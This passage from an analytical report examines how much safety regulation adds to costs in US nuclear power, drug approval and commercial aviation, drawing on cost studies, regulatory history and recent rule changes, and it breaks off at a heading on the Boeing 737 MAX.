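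Changing the rules during construction probably made plants much more expensive, and it raised costs most where builders were already disorganized. But none of these studies isolates how much safety rules added to the cost of a whole plant. The evidence therefore doesn't support quoting the fourfold increase as the cost of nuclear safety, as people often do.

### France, South Korea and China

France built most of its reactors from designs that originated with Westinghouse, but avoided the American increase in costs. A single state-owned utility ordered them in long series from one manufacturer and managed construction itself. When a requirement changed, its engineers could work out one solution for a whole series, while American utilities each had to solve the problem for their own plants. South Korea also began with imported designs and later built standardized series. The Breakthrough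 Institute's *Not Dead Yet* describes China as following the same approach, with long production runs of mature designs.

Lovering and colleagues collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, including France and South Korea but not China. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. Two of the three authors worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power.

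Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest. They also argued that the original paper used data selectively and ignored problems with the French figures. The omission of interest matters a great deal for safety rules, because a backfit that delays a finished plant for two years may add little to its overnight cost but greatly increase what the owner pays.

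China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, but independent cost figures for these countries are largely missing. France has also had trouble since its long series of reactors ended, and its reactor at Flamanville ran far over budget and schedule. Given the record abroad, a containment building, emergency cooling and strict inspection are unlikely to quadruple a plant's cost by themselves. But that record can't show how much of the American increase came from stricter rules, because countries also differed in wages, ownership and how steadily they ordered reactors.

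### Who paid, and why orders stopped

Most American utilities were local monopolies, and a state commission set their prices. The commission let a utility recover its running costs and earn a return on the capital it had invested. If a new requirement added $100 million to the cost of a plant, the utility could expect customers to repay that sum over time, plus a return. Competitors could not undercut it by building a less safe plant. Pass-through, the share of a cost that reaches customers, was therefore unusually high. Construction made up about 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so tripling construction costs would raise the cost of that electricity by about 140 percent.

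The arrangement's weakness was that a utility usually could not charge for a plant until it was running, and had to borrow or sell shares until then. Utilities' annual financing for new plants of all kinds grew from about $10 billion in 1970 to more than $28 billion in 1982, and over two-thirds of the 1982 total came from outside investors. In 1981 the average utility's shares sold for only 70 percent of their book value, so every new issue diluted the existing owners' stake. The proportion of utilities with one of the top two bond ratings fell from nearly 80 percent at the start of the 1970s to less than a quarter by the early 1980s.

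State commissions then began to disallow costs, barring utilities from charging customers for them. In 1985 New York's commission ruled that about $1.4 billion of spending on the Shoreham plant on Long Island had been imprudent. In 1987 consumer advocates at California's commission recommended that customers not pay for $4.4 billion of the roughly $5.5 billion spent on Diablo Canyon. The plant's owner accepted a settlement that tied its revenue to how much power the plant produced. In New Hampshire the main owner of the Seabrook plant went bankrupt in 1988, with its reactor complete but not yet licensed to run at full power.

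These refusals gave utilities a strong reason not to order more reactors, but they came too late to explain why orders stopped after 1978. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* gives several earlier causes, including slower growth in electricity demand. Demand grew by 7.1 percent a year from 1960 to 1972, but by only 2.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1982. Utilities had planned for the old rate, so they had too many power stations on the way. Between 1972 and 1983 they canceled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice the number of coal units they canceled. They canceled or indefinitely postponed all 13 nuclear orders placed after 1975.

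Utilities needed fewer plants because demand was weak, and they gave up on nuclear plants first partly because those cost more than coal plants. For 1988 to 1991 they still planned 43 gigawatts of new coal capacity but only 11 of nuclear, and the report predicted that they would cancel much of the nuclear capacity. A coal plant also took 40 to 50 percent less time to build, so its owner risked less if demand fell short again. Safety rules contributed to both the higher cost and the longer construction time of nuclear plants. If demand had not slumped, though, some utilities would probably have paid the higher price.

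### Plants that were already running

After Three Mile Island, owners of reactors already in operation also had to pay for changes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis of the Role of Regulation* (1989) examined spending on equipment and modifications at four plants from 1978 to 1987. Regulation accounted for 34 to 40 percent of this spending at three of the plants and about 65 percent at the fourth, which had a different type of reactor. The rest went on projects the utilities chose, such as replacing worn-out equipment. Four plants are too few to represent the industry, but these records separate required from voluntary work far better than the construction data do.

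At the plant with the best records, changes required because of Three Mile Island cost about $34 per kilowatt from 1980 to 1985, in 1982 dollars. All regulatory projects from 1978 to 1985 cost about $128 per kilowatt. The average reactor begun in the late 1960s had an overnight cost of between $623 and $1,062 per kilowatt, so eight years of new requirements equaled roughly 12 to 21 percent of the original cost. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the increases at plants under construction.

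The owner of an operating plant could also afford to spend more on compliance. The construction money was already spent, and closing the plant would have meant buying replacement power while still paying off the debt, so it was usually cheaper to comply and keep running. Some states made compliance easier by letting utilities recover the cost quickly. One of the two utilities in the Oak Ridge study could charge customers for regulatory projects as soon as it completed them, instead of spreading the cost over many years. Operators also set up their own inspection body after the accident.

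The industry as a whole therefore absorbed the cost of safety at its existing plants but not at new ones. Nuclear power still supplied about 20 percent of American electricity in 2019, close to its 1995 peak of 23 percent, and utilities had ordered almost all of the plants supplying it by the mid-1970s.

### Rewriting the rules since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadlines as nine months for proposals and 18 months for final rules. Electricity demand was growing quickly again, partly because of AI data centers, and Trump wanted to quadruple nuclear production.

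In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which has governed radiation protection for 50 years. The maximum doses for workers and the public would stay the same. Below those limits, operators would have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the maximum. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). He expected little change at existing large plants but thought companies designing small reactors could move faster.

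The argument against the proposal rests on the risk model regulators have long used, in which every additional dose of radiation slightly raises the chance of cancer. Under that model, lowering a dose that is already within the legal limit still lowers the risk. The US limit for workers is 50 millisieverts a year, but most reactor workers receive far less, partly because ALARA requires their employers to keep looking for reductions. Without that requirement, doses could rise substantially and remain legal. The NRC answers that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. The executive order also told the agency to reconsider the risk model. When Senator Patty Murray asked for more time for public comment, Nieh (2026) replied that 45 days was enough.

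The NRC published a 553-page proposal to overhaul reactor licensing at the start of July. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls it possibly the most consequential change of its kind in a generation. In September the NRC added a second broad proposal covering existing plants and new applicants. Faster licensing would reduce interest costs and the risk of rules changing halfway through a project. It would do less about slow construction, which was the larger problem at Vogtle.

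Some of the narrower rules are final. In October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants use test data from military and Energy Department reactors, the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Another rule finalized that month is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year. In November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts, which has reviewed reactor designs since the industry's early days, would concentrate on new designs and significant safety questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The deadline for final rules passed on November 23, 2026, but the radiation rule and the main licensing overhaul still appear to be proposals.

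## What does it cost to prove that a drug is safe and effective?

A new drug costs roughly $1 billion to bring to the American market, counting failed drugs and the return companies forgo on money tied up for about ten years. Like a nuclear plant, a drug needs a regulator's approval before it can earn anything, but most of the money goes to testing rather than construction. The approval rules date mainly from a 1962 law. In its first decade, that law probably doubled the cost of developing a new drug, but its share of today's cost is unknown.

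### What the 1962 law required

Since 1938, companies had needed to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. But a company could start selling the drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected, as Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*, an FDA article on the 1962 law. Companies also routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on patients.

Senator Estes Kefauver wanted a tougher drug law, partly to lower prices. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, his bill lacked support until the thalidomide disaster. Congress then passed a version that dropped most of the price measures and focused on safety and efficacy.

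The *Drug Amendments of 1962* made companies provide "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect they claim for it. The law defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. It also let the FDA require companies to submit the results of animal tests before trying a drug on people, and to keep records of what happened to the people in the trial. Doctors running a trial had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and get their consent, unless the doctors judged this impractical or against the patient's interests.

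Finally, the law replaced automatic clearance with full premarket approval. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market. The average wait for approval rose from 7 months before the law to 27 months by 1967 (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, 1978).

### Where the money and the years go

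Companies first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials then test mainly safety and dosage in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials check for signs that the drug works in patients with the disease, and phase 3 trials usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Some companies run phase 4 trials after approval.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of each stage from contracts that companies negotiated for trials between 2000 and 2018.

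| Stage | Months until the next stage | Patients per trial | Outlay per drug | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | – | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | 51 | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | 235 | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | 630 | $89.3 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | – | $2.6 million | 88% |
| Phase 4 | – | 708 | $40.9 million | – |

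*Averages across all types of drug, in 2018 dollars. The phase 4 outlay is what remains of the total after the other stages.*

The stages before approval take almost ten years. Phase 3 accounts for just over half of the cost because it needs so many patients. It costs about $53,000 per patient, less than the $81,000 in phase 1.

These costs add up to $172.7 million for a drug that succeeds, but only 8.5 percent of the drugs that enter laboratory and animal testing reach the market. To include the failures, Sertkaya and colleagues divided the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug starting that stage would win approval. The $11.8 million for laboratory and animal tests becomes about $139 million, since a company must test about 12 drugs to get one approved. Adjusting every stage this way raises the total to $515.8 million.

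The last step adds the cost of capital, because money spent on animal tests earns nothing for most of a decade and investors could have used it elsewhere. At a return of 11 percent a year after inflation, the total reaches $879.3 million. Failure and delay therefore account for about four-fifths of this total. Cancer drugs are the clearest example. A successful one takes only $84.7 million in spending, half the average, but so few succeed that the full cost is $1.2 billion.

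### Why the estimates differ

*R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) found estimates from $944 million to $2.8 billion per drug. The high figure comes from a 2016 study by Joseph DiMasi and colleagues, who used data that ten large companies reported confidentially, so outsiders cannot check it. Sertkaya and colleagues followed much of the same method but used actual contracts, and they estimated spending on clinical trials at $117.4 million per drug, about a third of DiMasi's figure for trials. Their estimate may be somewhat low, because their data missed some early and foreign trials.

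A 2020 study by Olivier Wouters and colleagues used only public information. It took development spending from companies' reports to investors, then added the cost of failures and a capital cost of 10.5 percent a year, as *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* (Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues, 2022) describes. The study found usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, mostly from small and medium-sized companies. The median cost was $985 million and the mean was $1.34 billion, according to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*.

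The gap between median and mean is even wider in a study from the research institute RAND. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) used the accounts of 268 companies to work out how much they spent for each month that a patient was in a trial. They applied that rate to every trial of 38 drugs approved in 2019. The median cost per drug was $708 million and the mean was $1.31 billion. Leaving out two drugs, one of which had unusually large trials, cut the mean to $950 million.

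The mean is a better guide than the median to what the industry absorbed, because multiplying the mean by the number of new drugs gives total spending, though the median better describes a typical drug. The estimates also depend on the assumed cost of capital. Mulcahy and colleagues used 8.1 percent a year, and their mean would have been $1.51 billion at the 11 percent that Sertkaya and colleagues used.

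Mulcahy and colleagues found that the 20 biggest spenders paid about 27 percent less per patient-month than other companies, which is evidence against the common explanation that DiMasi's figure is high because large companies pay more for trials. If drugs from large companies do cost more, the more likely reasons are bigger trials and more failures.

### How much of this comes from regulation?

None of these figures is an attributable cost, because companies would test drugs even without a regulator. They need to know which drugs to abandon, and a harmful drug can bring lawsuits and ruin a company's reputation. An executive at the drug maker Eli Lilly argued in the 1970s that companies would have adopted the new, more expensive safety tests out of self-interest. Companies also run trials to support marketing or find further uses for a drug. Mulcahy and colleagues included such trials and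 acknowledged that they are difficult to separate from the ones needed for approval.

Before NHTSA proposed requiring a safety device, it could count how many cars already had one. Drugs have no such baseline today, because a 1962 law made it illegal to sell an unproven new drug in the United States. The best evidence therefore comes from what changed when that law took effect.

Drug companies introduced 233 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman estimated how many there would have been without the law, using the method he applied to car safety two years later. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs depended on earlier changes in demand, such as the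 number of prescriptions. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year without the law, and the actual number was 16.

The law was meant to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so the fall alone doesn't show that patients lost anything. Peltzman checked ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. He concluded that the law had mostly blocked useful drugs. After subtracting the savings from avoiding ineffective drugs, he estimated that the law harmed consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases would, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021). Safety rules add a similar 6 percent to the price of a car, but that figure, unlike Peltzman's, doesn't subtract the benefits, which far exceed it.

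His model's main weakness is that it includes only demand, so it attributes the effects of everything else that changed to the law. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott argued that fewer adventurous drugs would have entered testing even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and Germany.

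In 1972, Martin Baily tried to separate the effect of the law from the effect of this depletion of research opportunities, and found that both mattered. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data to his model, the estimated effect of depletion almost vanished. That showed that his measure of depletion was unreliable, though depletion itself may still have been important.

### The comparison with Britain

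Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control. British companies worked with the same science and had the same fears after thalidomide, but they didn't have to prove efficacy until 1971. The researchers measured productivity as the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per dollar its industry spent on research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

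If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. A statistical version of this comparison, using the British decline of 15 percent a year, gave a factor of 2.3, and other versions gave factors as low as 1.8. The law would then account for 44 to 57 percent of the cost of a new drug in that period. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law substantially damaged innovation, but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

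Grabowski and colleagues designed the test to err toward understating the law's effect. Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so regulation probably caused some of the British decline too. After Britain began to require proof of efficacy, its productivity fell by 58 percent in the early 1970s, compared with 26 percent in the United States. But the test uses only one comparison country and two years of British data from before 1962. It also can't show how much of today's cost the law explains, because drug testing and standards have changed a great deal since.

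Patients also waited longer for drugs that did reach the market. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that beneficial drugs became available in Britain before they did in the United States, a delay he called the "drug lag". The lag was longer for heart drugs than for antibiotics, perhaps because it is easier to prove that an antibiotic works. American companies became steadily more likely to launch their own discoveries in Britain first.

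Mulligan revisited Peltzman's question with two recent cases. The first is generic drugs, which copy medicines that the FDA has already approved, so keeping them off the market protects few people from ineffective treatment. In 2015 the median generic application took 42 months to be approved. The FDA approved generics about a third faster after its leadership and priorities changed in 2017. Inflation-adjusted retail drug prices, which had risen over the previous two years, then fell slightly. Mulligan calculated that consumers gained more from the added competition than they lost from weaker incentives to invent drugs.

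The second case is the COVID-19 vaccines. Mulligan found that speeding up their approval had enormous benefits for health and the economy. He also noted that delay can itself be dangerous, because people turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's control while they wait. Both cases are good evidence that slow reviews do harm. They are much weaker evidence about whether companies should have to prove efficacy, since the vaccine makers completed large trials before the public got the vaccines.

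### Why companies could pay

The ban on unapproved drugs applies to every company that sells in the United States, so nobody can undercut a tested drug with a cheaper untested one. Patents also keep out copies of the same drug. According to FDA figures that Mulligan cites, a sole generic sells for 6 percent less than the brand-name drug, but generics sell for 56 percent less when there are three.

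A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials begin, so testing uses up much of that time. In 1984 the Hatch-Waxman Act let companies recover up to five years of it. In exchange, generic drug makers no longer had to repeat the original safety and efficacy trials. The longer monopoly partly compensated companies for the cost of testing, and patients and insurers paid for it through higher prices.

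Insurance makes it easier to charge those prices. Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, bases what it pays on average commercial prices. A company that raises its commercial price therefore collects more from Medicaid while losing hardly any Medicaid patients. American drug prices are two to three times those in other countries, according to Sertkaya and colleagues.

Even so, a company cannot simply add the cost of a trial to the price of the drug. Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues found no association between what companies spent developing a drug and what they charged for it. Companies appear to charge what buyers will pay, and to avoid drugs that seem unlikely to earn back the cost of testing. Drugs for rare diseases were the most clearly affected after 1962, much like the boat heaters in the earlier example. Congress later offered tax credits and a period of exclusive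 sales to companies that developed these drugs.

The industry's ability to pay was in doubt at first. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the annual return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for products introduced from 1966 to 1972. Profits later recovered, and operating profits at publicly traded American drug makers rose from 15.3 percent of sales in 1979 to 23.4 percent in 2018. The industry spent 17.7 percent of its sales on research and development of every kind in 2019. The amount companies spend only because of approval rules must be smaller than that, though it excludes the value of drugs that nobody developed.

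### Faster approval

Congress has mostly responded to complaints about the 1962 law by trying to speed up approval. Since 1992, companies have paid user fees that fund FDA reviewers, and the agency has promised to meet performance goals in return. Faster review benefits companies because they have already spent nearly all of a drug's development money by the time the FDA reviews it. Based on Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, shortening the review by a year would save about $85 million in capital costs per approved drug, while the review stage itself costs a company only $2.6 million.

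Research that Mulligan cites found that the 1992 reforms benefited both patients and companies with little loss of safety. But fees don't guarantee faster approval. Congress introduced them for generics in 2012, and the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 over the next three years.

Accelerated approval, which also dates from 1992, lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, that is likely to predict a real benefit. The company must confirm the benefit in later trials. More than a tenth of new drugs approved since 1992 have used this route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

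The route became especially controversial in 2021, when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared protein deposits from the brain, despite conflicting evidence on whether it slowed the disease. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* (Herder, 2023) argues that the problem goes beyond one drug and that the FDA needs structural reform to restore its scientific rigor. Surrogates are also common outside this route. Most approvals of cancer drugs for adults over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, according to *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

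The amount of evidence behind each approval has also fallen. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found a steady decline in the number of supporting studies. From 2017, new drugs most often had one supporting study. Companies must still prove that a drug is safe and effective, but they can now often do so with less evidence.

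### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently tried to shorten both reviews and trials. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that promise a decision within one to two months for selected drugs. A year later, in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA said that some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and that they could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is necessary. On Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, saving a year at that point would cut capital costs by at most about $37 million, because most of the spending comes later.

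In September the FDA launched a pilot program that pairs drug makers with research institutions to start human trials sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The wider HHS plan would still leave "self-inflicted" delays in place, according to Bilodeau (2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*). In October the FDA introduced a new framework for reviewing drugs for rare diseases, which one analyst said could make approval less of a "guessing game" for investors (Jensen, 2026, *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

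Requiring fewer trials could save more. The FDA traditionally expected two convincing trials, but *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 trade column in Clinical Supply Leader, treats a one-trial standard as current policy. The average drug in Sertkaya and colleagues' model goes through about three phase 3 trials. Running one of the same size instead would save roughly $60 million in outlays, though a company relying on a single trial would probably make it larger. Relying on one trial also risks letting an ineffective drug onto the market because of a chance result.

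It is hard to tell how long the recent policies will last. Marty Makary resigned as FDA commissioner in May 2026, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, backtracked on policies that Makary had issued in journal articles (RAPS, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*). Diamantas's resignation took effect on December 4, and the government has named Sara Brenner the next acting commissioner (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). FDA leaders can change how many trials they expect, but only Congress can repeal the requirement for substantial evidence.

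## What does aviation pay for its safety record?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much safety rules add to the price of an airliner or a ticket. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, has published costs for individual operating rules, and some come to only a few cents per passenger. The only estimates for certifying an aircraft and its software come from industry, mostly from companies that sell compliance services. Like a drug, an airliner needs approval before it goes into service, but the FAA also supervises how companies build, fly and repair it for decades afterwards.

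### Layers of approval

The FAA issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design once the maker has shown through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets federal standards. A separate production certificate covers the factory, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate confirming that it matches the approved design. An airline needs an operating certificate, and the FAA examines its training, maintenance and management before issuing one. Pilots and mechanics need licenses, and pilots also need a rating for the type of aircraft they fly. Europe approves new designs in largely the same way, according to *Aircraft Certification*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

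The layers depend on each other. If engineers assume that pilots will respond to a fault within a few seconds, the safety of the design depends on pilots doing so. After several accidents in the 1990s, the FAA set up a review of how certification, operations and maintenance affect safety, which produced the *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002). Most airlines already met a requirement to run a formal system for finding and controlling hazards, and the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended it to aircraft makers and more operators.

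### One failure in a billion flight hours

How reliable an aircraft system must be depends on what would happen if it failed.

| Worst result of a failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Much more work for the crew, or physical distress for passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
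| Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure dates to Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. They concluded that system failures should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the risk from every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the total. The 100 was a rough guess, but the FAA still uses the resulting figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

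No test could confirm such a low rate directly, because an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300,000 years to reach a billion hours. Aircraft makers have to rely on analysis and backups instead, and the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. If two independent computers can each control the same part of an aircraft, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which meets the standard.

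The calculation changes if nobody notices the first failure. If mechanics test the backup computer only every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed at any given moment averages about 1 in 200. The chance of losing both computers is then 1 in 20 million, which is 50 times too high. Earlier FAA rules did not fully control hidden failures. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires manufacturers to limit the risk from any pair of failures that could together destroy an aircraft, if either could stay hidden for more than one flight.

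Software is harder to deal with because its faults are design mistakes, not worn parts, so two computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same time. Complex software also has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts evidence of how carefully a company developed and checked its software, usually under the industry standard DO-178C. The standard sets five levels of assurance, from Level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to Level E for software that can't affect safety.

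Each level requires more thorough testing than the one below it. Suppose a program raises the panels that slow an aircraft after landing if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot or the autopilot has ordered it. Level C requires tests that run every statement in the program, which takes one test here. Level B also requires tests of both outcomes of each decision, which takes two. Level A also requires evidence that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, which takes four. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes these testing rules and the duty to trace every software requirement to the code and its tests.

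This work shows only that the developer followed a demanding process, not that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) warned that the approach was coming under strain as aircraft systems interacted more with each other.

### What certification costs

Estimates of certification as a share of development cost are too inconsistent to be useful. Siemens, which sells engineering software, puts the cost of certifying a commercial aircraft at $100 million in its marketing material. A new airliner can cost more than $10 billion to develop, so certification would be less than 1 percent of that. But Siemens claims in the same document that certification costs and delays sometimes use up as much money as development itself. Much of the disagreement is probably about what to count. A manufacturer would fly a new design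 many times before selling it even if no regulator existed, and nobody has separated those flights from the ones it makes only for the FAA.

According to Siemens, the Boeing 787 took eight years to go from application to certification, with 4,645 hours of test flights and more than 200,000 hours of work by FAA experts. That is only about 12 experts working full-time for the eight years, so the FAA's labor must have been a tiny part of the cost, far less than Boeing's engineering, testing and delays.

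The best available estimate for software comes from Hilderman, a consultant who trains companies to use the standard. In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, he puts the increase in initial software engineering costs at 25 to 40 percent, but some of his other estimates work out higher. He estimates that Level D software costs 15 percent more than good commercial software and that Level C takes 35 percent more effort than Level D, which would make Level C about 55 percent more expensive than commercial software. He considers the step from Level B to Level A minor, because most of the extra reliability comes from duplicate hardware, which greatly raises the cost of the product. He also argues that careful development saves money later by reducing rework and faults.

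Other industry figures cover the total cost of the work, not just the amount the standard adds. Synopsys' *coverity risk mitigation for do178c*, a sales document for a code-checking tool, puts it at $25 to $100 per line, and up to twice that for the most critical code. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of another checking tool, repeats a figure of more than $25 million to certify a complex Level A system and reports that developers produce 3 to 12 lines a day at that level. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, that is $83 to $333 per line.

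Testing accounts for much of this cost. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates from experience that writing the detailed tests takes about two days for each function in a program. Airbus has replaced some of these tests with mathematical proofs that the code meets its requirements. The company hasn't published its savings, but *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30 to 50 percent. If those surveys are right, the strictest assurance could cost considerably less under the same standard.

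All of these are compliance costs. They leave out capability penalties, such as the 1973 US ban on civil supersonic flight over land.

### Rest and experience rules for pilots

The FAA's figures for operating rules are much better than the industry's for certification, though they are still forecasts. In February 2009 a Colgan Air regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 by ordering new rules on pilots' rest and experience.

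The rest rule limits how long pilots can be on duty, with shorter limits at night and on days with many flights. Airlines must give pilots ten hours off before each duty period, including a chance to sleep for eight hours. FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) forecast that the rule would cost passenger airlines $390 million over about ten years, or roughly 5 cents per passenger. It put the benefits between $376 million and $716 million. The lower figure is slightly less than the cost, but the FAA adopted the rule for passenger airlines because it expected further benefits it could not quantify.

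The FAA originally proposed to apply its pilot rest rule to cargo airlines too, but exempted them because of the cost. Covering them would have cost $306 million, while preventing a fatal cargo crash was worth only $20 million to $33 million, because so few people would be on board. The rule would have had to prevent at least ten crashes to pay for itself.

The Independent Pilots Association, a union of pilots at the cargo carrier UPS, sued. Post & Parcel's *Tighter US pilot safety rules leave cargo operators exempt* reported that the union pointed out that the cost figures came from the cargo airlines, which had a reason to exaggerate them. Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012) reported that the union's president objected to addressing Congress's concern about fatigue "only if the price-is-right".

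While preparing its defense, the FAA found errors in its analysis and had the work redone. *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) raised the estimated cost of covering cargo airlines to $452 million and lowered the estimated benefits to between $3 million and $10 million, which strengthened the case for exempting them. Pilots' unions argued that Congress had told the agency to follow the science on fatigue and had not allowed it to weigh costs. The FAA replied that the law let it consider any other matter it thought appropriate, and kept the exemption.

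The experience rule was much more expensive, but Congress left the FAA little choice. Co-pilots had previously needed as few as 250 flight hours, and the law raised the standard minimum to 1,500, with reductions for military pilots and graduates of aviation degree programs. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put the net cost of the whole package at $4.4 billion and the benefits at $577 million, all from extra training that the FAA had added. The agency reported "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for the requirement that Congress had imposed, and both pilots in the Colgan crash had more than 1,500 hours.

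The rule has nevertheless lasted, and AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) describes its continuing effect on training costs and regional airlines' hiring. It cost more than nine times the higher estimate for the cargo rest rule, which the FAA rejected as too expensive. The main difference was that Congress had required the 1,500-hour rule by law but left the cargo rule to the FAA's judgment.

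### Safety after fares were deregulated

Until 1978 the federal government controlled which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. An airline could be fairly confident of recovering the cost of a safety measure, much as a utility could when building a power plant. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls but left the FAA's safety rules in place. New airlines entered the market, inflation-adjusted fares fell, and several established airlines went bankrupt. Critics expected competition to force airlines to cut back on safety.

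Accident rates instead continued their long decline. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found in 1989 that the risk of death on US domestic jets had fallen since deregulation, though airlines new to jet service had a worse record than established ones. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found no significant difference in safety between new and established airlines in a study published the same year. Neither study settles whether the newcomers were more dangerous, because fatal crashes are so rare that a few can change the record of a small group of airlines.

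Financial pressure seems to affect safety somewhat. The economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. The decline in the accident rate shows that airlines could keep paying for enforced safety rules after they lost their protection from competition. It doesn't show that competition had no effect on safety, because better engines, navigation and training also lowered the rate.

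The rules also became stricter after deregulation. Small commuter airlines took over many routes to small towns, and in 1995 the FAA required most of their scheduled services to meet the standards for larger airlines. In 1998 the agency set a goal of cutting the commercial fatal accident rate by 80 percent by 2007. A joint government and industry team later reported that the risk of death fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008.

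### The Boeing 737 MAX

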